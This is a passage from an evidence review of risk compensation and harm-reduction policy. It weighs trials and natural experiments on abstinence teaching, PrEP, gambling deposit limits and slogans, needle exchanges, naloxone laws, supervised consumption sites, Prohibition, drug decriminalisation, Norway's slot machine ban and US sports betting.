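*Abstinence Education* (Kim and Rector, 2008), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reached a more favourable verdict, counting positive results in 16 of 21 studies. Six of the 21 concerned virginity pledges, and teenagers who choose to pledge may have been more likely to wait anyway. Counting studies also gives weak and strong ones equal weight. The Cochrane reviewers avoided self-selection by including only trials that had assigned participants to groups.

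### The abstinence lesson that delayed sex

The best evidence for abstinence teaching came from a 2010 trial by John Jemmott of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues. They recruited 662 African American pupils with an average age of 12 from four city schools. *Teaching Teens About Abstinence May Delay Sexual Activity, Reduce Risk Behaviors*, a summary by the US National Institute of Mental Health, which funded the trial, describes five groups. One had eight hours of lessons on abstinence, and another had eight hours on condoms and safer sex. Two "comprehensive" groups covered both subjects, in eight or 12 hours. The control group learned about diet, exercise and other healthy habits.

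Among pupils who had not had sex before the trial, 33.5% of the abstinence group had sex over the next two years, compared with 48.5% of the control group. The safer-sex and comprehensive lessons did not significantly delay first sex, but they did not hasten it either, as some opponents of such teaching had feared they would. The comprehensive lessons did reduce the share of pupils who had recently had more than one partner, to about 9%, compared with 14% in the control group. None of the lessons changed how consistently pupils used condoms.

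Jemmott's lesson differed from the federally funded ones in goal and tone. *New data on abstinence* explains that it encouraged pupils to wait until they were ready for sex, rather than until marriage. It did not present sex as shameful, and the researchers told teachers not to disparage condoms and to correct any false beliefs about them. These differences meant the lesson did not meet the federal criteria for abstinence funding. In *Taking the Morality Out of Abstinence Sex-Ed*, Jemmott told The Pennsylvania Gazette that this was a critical reason for its success.

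The teaching method may also have mattered. Pupils met in groups of six to eight for games, discussion and practice at resisting pressure, and received $20 for each session they attended. They may have paid more attention than a whole class would in a compulsory lesson.

*Mediation and Moderation of an Efficacious Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention* (Zhang, Jemmott and Jemmott, 2015) examined why the lesson had worked. The lesson strengthened pupils' belief that waiting would benefit them, for example by helping them reach their goals. Pupils who believed this more strongly were less likely to intend to have sex soon, and those with weaker intentions were less likely to start. Neither beliefs about the harms of sex nor knowledge of HIV explained the effect. The researchers therefore advised teachers to stress the gains from abstinence instead of the dangers of sex. The evidence for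 this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because the trial did not randomly assign beliefs. Two of the three researchers receive royalties from sales of the curriculum.

*Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates* directly compares an eight-hour lesson on abstinence alone with an eight-hour comprehensive lesson that also covered contraception. After two years, 64 of 95 pupils (67%) in the abstinence group had still not had sex, compared with 57 of 97 (59%) in the comprehensive group. Chance could easily produce this gap in groups of this size, so the trial does not establish that teaching abstinence alone is better than teaching it alongside contraception.

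Walker, Inoa and Coppola (2016), in *Evaluation of Promoting Health Among Teens Abstinence-Only Intervention in Yonkers, NY*, tested the same abstinence lesson in a larger trial of 1,319 pupils of similar age, most of them Hispanic. A year later, those who had taken the lesson were as likely to have had sex as those who had taken a general health course. Poor teaching seems unlikely to explain this, since teachers delivered 92% of the planned content and about 85% of pupils attended both days, according to the Office of Population Affairs' *Evaluation Abstract* (2020). However, the follow-up was half as long as Jemmott's, so fewer pupils in either group would have started having sex, and a delay would have been harder to detect.

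In comments published by Penn Medicine, Jemmott himself had warned against basing policy on a single study. He later tested abstinence lessons that parents and adolescents attended together. *Effect of Parent‐Based Sexual Health Education on Parent–Adolescent Communication* reports that only one of the two versions reduced the number of sexual partners, and neither changed condom use.

The trials suggest that abstinence teaching can occasionally delay an activity among children who have not begun it, but usually does not. Even the successful lesson provides little evidence about those who have already started, because the headline result excludes the pupils in Jemmott's trial who had already had sex, about 23% of the total. The heroin trials involved only people who were already dependent, and the abstinence approach did much worse for them than maintenance.

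### HIV-prevention pills and risk compensation

PrEP, or pre-exposure prophylaxis, is medication people take before sex to prevent HIV infection. Opponents worried that men on PrEP would stop using condoms. Placebo trials had shown that the medicine worked, but they tested this concern poorly, because a man who doesn't know whether his pill is real has less reason to feel protected.

In *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) enrolled 544 gay and other men who have sex with men at 13 English clinics. All had recently had anal sex without a condom. Half were to start a daily HIV-prevention pill immediately and the other half after a year, and participants were told which they were getting. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the delayed group, an infection rate 86% lower. The organisers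 ended the delay early and offered everyone the pill.

The drug does not seem to have failed in any of the three men who became infected. One had probably caught HIV before starting the pills, and the other two had apparently stopped taking them. The manufacturer, Gilead, provided the pills and part of the funding, which is a reason for some caution, but the gap between the groups is hard to attribute to bias.

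There were some signs of risk compensation. After a year, 21% of men in the immediate group reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% in the delayed group. The total number of partners did not differ significantly. Only 406 men returned the one-year questionnaire, and too few kept the monthly records that would have shown how each man's behaviour changed.

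Clinic tests, which did not depend on the men's memories, found a bacterial sexually transmitted infection in 57% of the immediate group and 50% of the delayed group during the trial. But men collecting pills visited more often and took more tests, so their infections were more likely to be found. The difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for this, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase.

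Some men may therefore have taken more risks, but the pill's protection against HIV far outweighed any effect of this on HIV infections. The 86% figure already includes any risk compensation, since the researchers counted infections among men who knew they were on the drug. In terms of the earlier worked example, they measured the combined result of *r* and *g* among the men in the trial. The pill doesn't protect against gonorrhoea or syphilis, so a trial has to count those infections separately.

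### Deposit limits that gamblers can change

A deposit limit caps how much money a customer can pay into a gambling account per week or month. Most of these limits are voluntary. Since May 2019, Australia has required licensed online betting companies to offer them and to prompt customers about them regularly, but customers still decide whether to have one, as Hing, Browne and colleagues (2021) explain in *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia*.

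Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, tested whether prompting gamblers to set a deposit limit reduces their losses. A publicly governed gambling company on Finland's Åland Islands randomly assigned new customers to one of four groups. Three groups saw the prompt at different points, and the fourth had to find the limit-setting tool themselves. For 90 days, the researchers followed 4,328 people who mainly played online slots.

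| Group | Set a limit | Later raised or removed it (share of those who set one) | Reached it at least once (share of those who set one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 6.5% | 40.6% | 74% |
| Prompt at registration | 45.0% | 31.4% | 47% |
| Prompt before first deposit | 38.8% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Prompt after first deposit | 21.9% | 39.0% | 61% |

The prompts led many more people to set limits but made no difference to the amount of money lost, either overall or among the most active tenth of players, who might have had the most to gain.

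Several features of the trial help explain this. Customers chose the size of their limit and could raise or remove it after a seven-day wait. When they reached the limit, the site showed them a link to change it. Most had little need for a limit, since the typical customer gambled on three days out of 90 and more than a quarter never came back after their first day. The researchers could not see whether customers who hit a limit went on to another company's site.

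The trial also shows that comparing people who choose a safeguard with people who don't can mislead, because the result depends on who chooses it. Among customers who received no prompt, those who set a limit lost more than those who did not, perhaps because people with a gambling problem had sought help. But among customers who saw a prompt at registration, those who set a limit and kept it lost less than those who set none.

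That problem affects two studies often taken as support for limits. Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, sent messages about limits to customers of four Australian betting sites. Of the 31,989 customers in the trial, 26,560 were eligible for the analysis. The messages led to a small increase in limit-setting, and customers who set limits then bet and lost less than those who did not. But the researchers had randomly assigned the messages, not the limits, so customers who set one may already have decided to cut down.

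The other study followed 49,560 players from seven countries for a year, without randomisation. Medical Xpress' *Voluntary limit-setting can keep intense online gamblers in check* (2020) reported a significant fall in spending among the heaviest-gambling tenth. People selected for heavy recent gambling tend to gamble less later, with or without a limit, so the tool may not have caused all of the fall. A release from the journal's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert, lists two of the study's three authors as employees of neccton, an Austrian company that supplies software for responsible gambling programmes.

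The design of a limit-setting tool can change the limits people choose. BIT, a British behavioural research company, ran a trial with more than 1,700 customers of a large online gambling company. Some saw the usual drop-down menu, which included very high amounts, and others saw redesigned versions. BIT reported that customers who saw the redesigned versions set limits almost 50% lower. Those who saw the usual menu also deposited more over the next 30 days, but the trial was too small to be sure that the menu was the cause.

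GambleAware, a British charity, reported that in trials with Sky Betting and Gaming and Bet365, a simpler route to the tools also led more at-risk customers to set limits or take a break. Telling customers that they gambled more riskily than other people did not have this effect. As with Ivanova's prompts, getting people to use a tool was easier than showing that it reduced their losses.

### Warning messages

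British gambling companies have also relied on slogans, the first of which was "When the fun stops, stop". Newall (2020) tested versions of it in three experiments, including one with 1,000 people on a football betting platform. The message did not reduce betting in any of them. In one experiment, people who saw it bet a larger share of their money, but this was the only clear sign among several measures that the message had backfired.

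In October 2021 most of the gambling industry switched to the safer gambling message "Take Time to Think". Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the ‘take time to think’ safer gambling message*, invited 2,305 online gamblers to play roulette for real money. One group saw no message, a second saw it throughout the game, and a third also saw it in a pop-up immediately before playing. Neither way of showing the message had a credible effect on how much people bet, how fast they played, how many times they spun the wheel or whether they clicked for information about getting help.

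BIT's *Lower-risk gambling guidelines* (2022) reported somewhat better results for the slogan "Take Time to Think". In an online experiment with 2,034 frequent gamblers, more people said they would spend less time gambling after seeing the slogan than after seeing guidelines on lower-risk gambling or a tobacco-style warning. The three campaigns did not differ in how much money people said they would spend. When BIT asked what other gamblers would do, the tobacco-style warning did better than the slogan.

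These results are compatible, because one experiment measured what people did with real money and the other measured what they said they would do. A slogan might still influence people over several years, which neither experiment could detect. But there is little reason to expect it to interrupt someone in the middle of a game. Break reminders in chatbots also leave the user free to carry on, so this should lower expectations of them too.

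### The dispute over "responsible gambling"

Critics object that "responsible gambling" programmes put the burden on the customer. The company designs a fast game and profits when people lose, while the customer has to notice the problem, find the tool, choose a sensible limit and resist changing it. The people who most need to do this may be the least able to. Ivanova and colleagues cite evidence that problem gamblers are more likely than others to exceed limits they set themselves. BIT describes gamblers who make sensible plans while calm and abandon them in the excitement of play.

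Few gamblers use the tools without encouragement. In one earlier study that Ivanova and colleagues cite, only 1.2% of a betting site's customers (567 of 47,134) had set a deposit limit. Ivanova and colleagues also warn that companies could use unproven tools to advertise themselves as responsible, which might make customers feel safe enough to gamble more. Light cigarettes are a precedent for that kind of risk compensation.

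The industry and its supporters reply that most customers gamble without serious harm and should not lose their freedom because of a minority. Surveys partly support this, since online gamblers tend to find voluntary limits useful and compulsory ones patronising. Companies also warn that restrictions could drive customers to illegal sites.

The first argument fits the many customers in the Åland trial who played once or twice and left. It is a weaker defence of relying on voluntary tools for heavy gamblers, because prompting them to set limits did not reduce their losses either. The argument about illegal sites could be right, but a trial on one company's customers cannot test it.

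None of the gambling trials described here tested a binding limit, so the failure of optional tools is a reason to look for something stronger but not evidence that a binding limit would work. BIT has called for more randomised trials on live gambling sites, but these usually need the cooperation of companies that would lose income if a safeguard succeeded.

### People, norms and markets outside the trials

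A trial measures effects on its participants, who can differ greatly from the wider population. Men in PROUD's delayed group caught HIV at about seven times the estimated rate for gay and bisexual men attending English sexual health clinics. McCormack and colleagues calculated that giving 13 such men the pill for a year would prevent one infection. Among men at lower risk, the number would be much higher. The calculation also leaves out infections prevented outside the trial, since a man who avoids HIV cannot pass it on to later partners.

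The Swedish heroin patients had sought treatment, and Jemmott's pupils had volunteered with their parents' permission, so the results may not apply to people who avoid clinics or to families who would refuse such lessons. A heroin trial can also show whether maintenance helps patients, but not whether the existence of maintenance clinics makes people who have never used heroin more willing to try it.

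Effects on social norms are especially hard to detect. If a government's support for PrEP made condomless sex more acceptable across the country, attitudes would shift in both groups of a trial, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change. A similar problem arises within schools, where pupils who have taken a lesson talk to friends in the control group. Some of the lesson's effect can then spread to the control group, which makes the lesson look less effective than it was.

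Trials are usually too small to show how markets would respond to a policy. Drug dealers have no reason to change what they sell when 20 people in Stockholm take buprenorphine, but they might if a whole country closed its clinics. A gambling company might accept lower deposits from a few hundred customers for a month, but respond to a national deposit limit with faster games or more advertising. A trial that randomly assigns existing customers to a safer product also cannot show how many new customers the product would attract, which is one of the three quantities needed to calculate total harm.

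## Natural experiments with bans and with safer-use services

When a county opens a needle exchange, its health records cover everyone who lives there, including people who never visit the exchange and people who start injecting because it exists. Natural experiments can therefore measure the wider effects that trials miss.

Most of these studies compare changes in places that adopted a policy with changes in places that did not. If, for example, HIV diagnoses fall by 20% in counties that open a syringe exchange and by 5% in counties that do not, researchers would credit the exchanges with the extra 15 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the policy. Critics usually attack that assumption first, because governments do not choose places at random.

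### Needle exchanges

Needle exchanges exist mainly to prevent HIV, and there is good evidence that they do. Vital Strategies, a public health organisation that supports the programmes, reports in its summary *New study finds syringe access programs prevented thousands of HIV cases* that they prevented 10,592 cases in Philadelphia and 1,891 in Baltimore over ten years. The researchers compared actual diagnoses with a forecast based on earlier trends. Effective HIV treatment, which also makes patients less infectious, became available in the same period and may explain part of the difference.

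Vital Strategies also maintains that syringe exchanges reduce overdose deaths, but *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) found the opposite. Packham compared 79 American counties where 86 exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. HIV diagnoses fell by about one per county per year, but opioid deaths rose by two or three. Packham repeated the analysis in 105 ways, changing the sample, the comparison counties and the statistical model.

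| Outcome | Main estimate | Analyses that agreed on the direction | Analyses significant at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV diagnoses | 15.4% fall | 95 of 105 | 24 of 105 |
| Opioid deaths | 21.6% rise | 105 of 105 | 86 of 105 |

The evidence of extra deaths in these data is stronger than the evidence of prevented infections. If both estimates are right, the exchanges raised total harm in the counties that opened them, because the extra overdoses were fatal, while HIV is now treatable.

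Packham suggests that exchanges make injecting cheaper, introduce users to one another and lead them to expect leniency from the police. The rise in deaths was largest in poor and rural counties, and where exchanges opened after fentanyl arrived. Treatment is often scarce in rural areas, and at one exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% of clients accepted a referral to treatment. The timing also makes sense, because a small increase in injecting causes more deaths when each injection is more dangerous. However, Packham could not observe how much people injected, so the explanation remains a guess.

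The strongest rival explanation is that fentanyl reached these counties sooner or in larger amounts. Deaths had followed similar trends in both groups before the exchanges opened, and comparing counties with their immediate neighbours still showed an increase. Traffic and alcohol deaths did not rise, which makes a general decline in local health less likely. But a local surge in fentanyl would also have left traffic and alcohol deaths unchanged, and it might have been why officials opened an exchange.

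In *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real-world drug environments*, a review for the R Street Institute, a think tank, McKenna points out that Packham's data omit programmes that had closed and do not record which services each one offered. Only a little over half of American syringe exchanges supply naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. If the extra deaths occurred mainly around exchanges without naloxone, the remedy would be to supply it there rather than close the exchanges.

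Closing a syringe exchange may not undo the effects of opening it, because clients have come to depend on it. Pieters (2026) describes a University of Colorado model of cuts to American exchanges. In the worst case, the model projects 39,600 extra deaths, including 15,600 from overdoses. The projections depend on what the researchers assumed about how exchanges affect overdoses, a question that Packham's study reopened.

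### Naloxone laws

Naloxone raises the question of risk compensation more directly, because it makes an overdose less likely to kill. American states passed laws at different times to let ordinary people obtain and administer it. Some politicians feared the laws would encourage drug use. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, Governor Paul LePage of Maine vetoed a naloxone bill partly for that reason.

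*With a Little Help from My Friends*, by the economist Daniel Rees and colleagues, compared states between 1999 and 2014, using the fact that they adopted the laws at different times. It found that opioid deaths fell by 9% to 11% after a state adopted one, and it found no increase in the recreational use of prescription painkillers.

Doleac and Mukherjee used the same kind of comparison in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022) but reached a different conclusion. They found that opioid-related emergency visits and thefts rose after the laws took effect, while deaths did not measurably fall. They think some people took more risks because they expected to survive an overdose, and that deaths from the extra overdoses offset the lives saved.

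Emergency visits are a poor measure of risk-taking in this case. They could rise simply because naloxone revives people who would otherwise have died at home, some of whom then go to hospital. The thefts are harder to explain by improved survival.

The data also had serious problems. *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* (Alexeev, 2026) found that the original study misdated some laws and used Google search data that nobody could verify. After correcting the errors and adding another comparison group, Alexeev found no effect on emergency admissions for opioids, and told Filter that the corrected estimate was "a very precise zero". Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* also reports that hospital records were missing for certain quarters in 15 states, and that opioid-related thefts in the police data were close to zero in 2015.

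The best-known claim of risk compensation from naloxone therefore now has little support. That does not prove Rees and colleagues right about deaths, since Alexeev studied hospital admissions. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025), a summary from an American economics research organisation, shows that insurance claims for naloxone rose in states that adopted access laws after the Narcan nasal spray came on the market. Rees and colleagues' data end before then, which weakens their estimate because pharmacies may have supplied little naloxone in those years. If so, the laws may not have caused the reduction in deaths. However, community groups were also handing out the drug, and insurance claims would not show that.

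### Opening supervised consumption sites

At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs they bought elsewhere, and trained staff treat any overdoses. The first authorised site in North America, Insite, opened in Vancouver in 2003. In a 2011 paper in *The Lancet*, Brandon Marshall and colleagues compared overdose deaths before and after it opened. The death rate fell by 35% within 500 metres of the site and by 9% in the rest of the city. Other changes in that neighbourhood, such as new services or a different drug supply, could account for some of the gap.

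A study of Sydney's first supervised injecting site found no change in local overdose deaths. Heroin had become scarce in Australia shortly before the site opened, which made any effect hard to detect.

Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, reviewed six later studies, all from Canada. The two with comparison groups, in Ontario and British Columbia, found no significant province-wide difference in opioid deaths, though the Ontario study found fewer deaths in London and Thunder Bay. In Alberta, a study without a comparison group found about six fewer deaths a month in Edmonton after its sites opened, but no change in Red Deer or Lethbridge.

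These results seem to conflict with what happens inside the sites. Between 2017 and 2024, staff at federally authorised Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses, and Gariépy and colleagues report that nobody died on the premises. The results differ partly because many of those people would have survived anyway, and partly because most drug use takes place elsewhere. A site can therefore protect its clients without noticeably changing the death rate in a health district that may cover thousands of square kilometres.

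The British Columbia study left out Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, where Insite is and where deaths were highest, because no other area was similar enough to compare it with. Its result therefore excludes the neighbourhood with the most to gain.

People have often opposed supervised consumption sites because they fear crime. McGill University's *Do supervised consumption sites bring increased crime?* describes a study of police data from 2014 to 2025 for the areas within 400 metres of nine Toronto sites. The researchers concluded that the data did not support those fears.

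### Closing supervised consumption sites

Recent closures in Alberta and Ontario have provided the opposite experiment, in which people lost a service they already used. Alberta announced in September 2024 that it would close Red Deer's site, and closed it on 31 March 2025. Researchers at the Canadian Centre of Recovery Excellence (CoRE), a provincial agency, followed 381 people who had used the site and compared them with 300 clients of a site in Lethbridge that stayed open.

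The study, published in the journal *Addiction* in March 2026, did not show a significant increase in deaths, emergency visits or ambulance calls. After the announcement, more Red Deer clients began taking methadone or similar medication. Nathaniel Day, the lead author, told Global News that people who use such sites "can be helped" into treatment. An opinion piece in City Journal, a conservative magazine, suggested the site might have made drug use comfortable enough to discourage treatment.

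ODPRN's *Critical Appraisal of “Healthcare utilization and mortality after overdose prevention site closure”* (2026), by a group of Canadian drug policy researchers, gives several reasons to doubt that the closure was harmless. The study was too small to detect moderate effects. It could reliably detect an increase in ambulance calls only if they almost doubled, and only 11 clients died in the 26 weeks before and after the closure. Hospital admissions increased relative to Lethbridge, but CoRE's press release did not mention this. The release said that closing the site had led to no increase in overdose deaths, but the paper had not reported overdose deaths separately. CATIE, a Canadian health information organisation, notes that the study itself cautioned that it lacked the power to detect changes in deaths.

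The increase in treatment has another plausible cause. In December 2024, a mobile addiction clinic opened in the same car park as the Red Deer site and offered clients transport to treatment. The day after the site closed, the province sent out a team to look for people overdosing nearby. Lethbridge got neither service. The number of Red Deer clients taking the medication declined after the closure, and the comparison with Lethbridge found little lasting difference. At best, the study shows the effects of a closure with six months' notice and extra help, so it provides little evidence about abrupt closures.

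ODPRN also criticises the researchers for not disclosing conflicts of interest. Day had received payment as an expert witness for Ontario's government, which was defending its closures in court. Several of the critics have long studied and supported harm reduction services, so they were hardly neutral either, but readers can check their points about the size of the study and the new clinic against the published figures.

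Citywide numbers look worse. *Red Deer EMS calls for opioid responses rose drastically after OPS closed* (Red Deer Advocate, 2026) reported 263 ambulance responses to opioid incidents in the nine months after the closure, up from 124 in the same months of 2024. *Red Deer opioid deaths rose after supervised consumption site closed* (Policy Options, 2026) reported a 58.3% increase in opioid deaths.

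Neither figure isolates the effect of the closure. Carfentanil, an opioid far stronger than fentanyl, was present in 4% of people who died of overdoses in Red Deer in 2024 and in 36% in 2025. In Lethbridge the share rose only from zero to 6%. A more lethal drug supply alone could have caused the extra deaths, or it could have made losing the site more dangerous. Ambulance calls are also a misleading measure of a closure's effect, because site staff treat many overdoses without calling an ambulance. When the site closes, such overdoses start to appear in ambulance records.

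Toronto's figures are similarly hard to interpret. Ontario ordered nine sites to close in March 2025, and The Pointer's *The closure of Niagara’s safe consumption and treatment site causes immediate impacts* (2026) describes further closures in June 2026. In CP24's *Overdoses at Toronto drop-in centres have spiked* (2025), a network of day centres for poor and homeless people reported a "devastating jump" in overdoses in the months after four of the city's sites closed. This suggests that overdoses moved to the day centres, where staff had come to serve meals.

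Deaths followed a different pattern, at least at first. The City of Toronto's *Overdoses in Homelessness Services Settings* reports 13 drug deaths among shelter residents in 2025, a 52% decrease, while non-fatal overdose calls rose from 47 a month in 2025 to 86 a month in 2026. CP24's *Drug overdoses in Toronto have almost doubled since last January* (2026) quotes a city health official saying that opioid deaths had fallen in 2024 and through much of 2025. Fentanyl deaths were falling across North America at the time, so the closures could have caused deaths even as the total declined. Testing this would require comparing similar cities with and without closures.

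Alberta's supervised consumption site in Lethbridge and the only one in Calgary closed on 30 June 2026, according to Patterson (2026), *Calgary, Lethbridge supervised consumption sites close, province shifts to treatment*. Three sites remain in the province, two in Edmonton and one in Grande Prairie.

### Sex education, school condoms and abstinence mandates

Teenage births have fallen for decades across the United States, so a programme can look successful even if it does nothing. To account for this, Mark and Wu (2022), in *More comprehensive sex education reduced teen births*, compared changes in the teenage birth rate in 55 counties where organisations had received federal grants for teaching that covered contraception as well as abstinence with changes in other counties. The grants reduced the rate by more than 3%.

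The result covers whole counties, including many teenagers who never took the lessons, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The main alternative explanation is that organisations that win grants tend to work in places already making other efforts to reduce teenage pregnancy.

Giving pupils condoms without counselling may have increased teenage births. In the early 1990s, fear of HIV led some American school districts to hand out condoms. Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman, economists at the University of Notre Dame, compared teenage births in those places with births elsewhere, before and after the programmes began. In *The Incidental Fertility Effects of School Condom Distribution Programs* (2018), they estimated that access to condoms had increased teenage births by about 10%. Births rose only where the programmes did not require counselling.

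Risk compensation could explain this, if the programmes led some pupils to have sex when they would otherwise have waited. Others may have switched from the contraceptive pill to condoms, which fail more often, so births would rise without any increase in sex. Districts may also have adopted the programmes because they expected more teenage pregnancies, or those with counselling may have been better organised in other ways. Even so, the finding suggests that a safety product can do harm without the advice that should come with it. Births also do not measure how many HIV infections the condoms prevented, which was the purpose of the programmes.

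Mandates for abstinence teaching have not done better. *The Effects of State-Mandated Abstinence-Based Sex Education on Teen Health Outcomes* (2017), by Jillian Carr and Analisa Packham, compared states that required schools to stress abstinence with states that did not, and found no effect on teenage births or abortions. This agrees with most of the randomised trials. However, a mandate may change little in the classroom if schools already taught that way or if teachers ignore it, so the study is better evidence about the effects of the laws than about the effects of the teaching itself.

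### Alcohol Prohibition in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Illegal sellers published no sales figures, so economists have to estimate consumption from its effects.

Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) uses deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals to estimate how much Americans drank under the ban. They estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered within several years to between 60% and 70%. The ban therefore still reduced drinking substantially after illegal suppliers had organised.

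Prohibition's effect on health was smaller. Angela Dills and Miron, in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (2004), compared states that had banned alcohol at different times and estimated that Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis by 10% to 20%. A simple comparison with earlier years would attribute a much larger drop to Prohibition, because cirrhosis deaths were already falling before 1920, partly due to wartime restrictions on brewing and distilling and existing bans in many states.

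Repeal provides a second test, because it let states and counties choose whether to allow alcohol. David Jacks, Krishna Pendakur and Hitoshi Shigeoka, in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2021), found that infant deaths rose by a few per cent in counties that allowed alcohol. They also rose in dry counties next to wet ones, presumably because residents could cross the county line to buy it. Counties that chose to stay dry may have differed in other ways, such as religion or income, but the choices of dry border counties don't easily explain the increase there.

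Illegal supply caused harms that must be weighed against these gains. Some bootleggers resold industrial alcohol, which manufacturers had poisoned under government rules so that nobody would drink it. Drinkers who could not tell what they were buying went blind or died. Gangs fought over the trade, and many police officers took bribes. Cirrhosis figures do not measure these harms, so fewer liver deaths do not by themselves show that Prohibition lowered total harm. Prohibition could still have reduced drinking despite the gangs, though popular accounts often assume that the gangs show it did not.

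### Decriminalisation in Portugal and Oregon

In July 2001, Portugal stopped treating possession of small amounts of drugs as a crime. People found with up to ten days' supply go before a local panel, which can fine them or refer them to treatment. Selling drugs is still a crime.

Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens, in *What Can We Learn from the Portuguese Decriminalization of Illicit Drugs?* (2010), compared Portugal with Spain and Italy. Adults in Portugal reported slightly more drug use after decriminalization, but so did people in Spain and Italy. Problematic use and drug-related deaths fell in Portugal. New HIV diagnoses among people who used drugs dropped from about 1,000 in 2001 to fewer than 100 a year by the early 2010s.

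Decriminalisation probably does not account for most of this. Portugal was expanding methadone treatment and needle exchange at the same time, under a strategy adopted two years earlier, and both can prevent HIV even where possession is a crime. It is safer to conclude that, in a country that was also paying for treatment, removing criminal penalties did not cause the surge in drug use that opponents had predicted.

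Oregon tried a similar policy under worse conditions. From February 2021, under Measure 110, people caught with small amounts of any drug faced a $100 fine, which they could avoid by calling a helpline for a health assessment. Few called, and much of the promised treatment money arrived late.

Noah Spencer, in *Does Drug Decriminalization Increase Unintentional Drug Overdose Deaths?* (2023), compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its earlier death rate. Spencer estimated that Measure 110, Oregon's drug decriminalization law, caused 182 additional overdose deaths in 2021, a 23% increase. Other researchers then argued that the comparison had missed the arrival of fentanyl. Dellplain (2024), in *Drug decriminalization did not increase overdose deaths, analysis shows*, reported on a study that measured fentanyl's spread through each state's drug supply and, after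 accounting for it, found no link between Measure 110 and overdose deaths.

Fentanyl reached the western states later than the eastern ones, and Scientific American reported in 2024 that fentanyl deaths were still rising quickly in the West while the national total fell. Oregon changed its law at about the time its drug supply became more lethal, so researchers cannot use states where fentanyl had arrived years earlier to estimate what would have happened in Oregon without the law.

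If Oregon's decriminalisation law helped fentanyl to spread, for example by attracting dealers, adjusting for fentanyl would hide part of the harm the law caused. But fentanyl was also spreading in nearby states that had kept their criminal penalties, so it is the more likely cause of most of the extra deaths. Oregon's legislature restored criminal penalties for possession from September 2024, before the dispute was resolved.

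### Norway's slot machines

Norway provides the best example of a successful ban. In the early 2000s, privately run slot machines stood in shops, kiosks and petrol stations across the country. In July 2006 the government stopped them from accepting banknotes, and a year later it removed them. From about the start of 2009, Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, installed a smaller number of new machines. Players needed a personal card that capped their losses, initially at 400 kroner a day and 2,200 kroner a month, and the machines imposed breaks.

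Ingeborg Lund, in *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers when EGMs are Banned* (2009), surveyed slot machine players before and after the machines were removed. The players gambled less often afterward, reported fewer problems and showed little sign of moving to other games. Calls to the national gambling helpline also fell. A 2010 study by Marianne Hansen and Ingeborg Rossow found that the earlier restriction on banknotes had reduced slot machine use among teenagers by about a fifth.

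Norway removed all its gambling machines at once, so none of its regions could serve as a comparison. Some players would have cut down anyway, since people with a gambling problem in one survey often have a milder one in the next. People whose gambling was getting worse may also have been less willing to answer a second survey. But these weaknesses can't easily explain why play, reported problems and helpline calls all fell at about the same time.

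Gambling problems in Norway fell during the 18 months when there were no legal machines, so the timing doesn't support citing Norway as proof that binding limits work, as supporters sometimes do. The new machines may have helped to prevent a return to the old level of harm, or to keep players away from illegal games, but those surveys cannot show it. Internet gambling has also become much easier since 2007, so the same ban might lead more players to switch to other gambling today.

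### Online sports betting in the United States

In May 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from allowing sports betting. Many states then legalised it at different times, often including betting on mobile phones. This let economists compare household finances in states that had legalised sports betting with those in states that had not yet done so.

Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio examined the credit records of millions of Americans in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (2024). Average credit scores fell by about 0.3% after legalisation, and by more where people could bet online. The decline is small, but the average includes the many people who never bet. Bankruptcies, which are rare, rose by more than a quarter.

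In *Gambling Away Stability* (2024), Scott Baker and colleagues tracked households' bank transactions. After the legalisation of sports betting, households invested about $2 less for every dollar they bet, and they did not offset their bets by spending less on other gambling or entertainment. Households already short of money also ran up more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often.

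The gambling industry argues that legalisation mostly moves existing bets from illegal bookmakers to licensed companies. If that were all that happened, betting would become more visible in bank records, but household debts should not increase. The pandemic is a more serious alternative explanation, because many states legalised betting around the time that government relief payments raised household incomes and then ended, and the effects may have varied by state. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared states that legalised betting at different dates. A larger effect from online betting than from in-person betting is also what one would expect if betting itself were responsible.

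Under the old ban, Americans could still bet through a bookmaker or a foreign website. But legal apps and their advertising brought in customers whom illegal sellers had not reached, so the ban seems to have kept many people from betting.

### Why some bans reduced harm more than others

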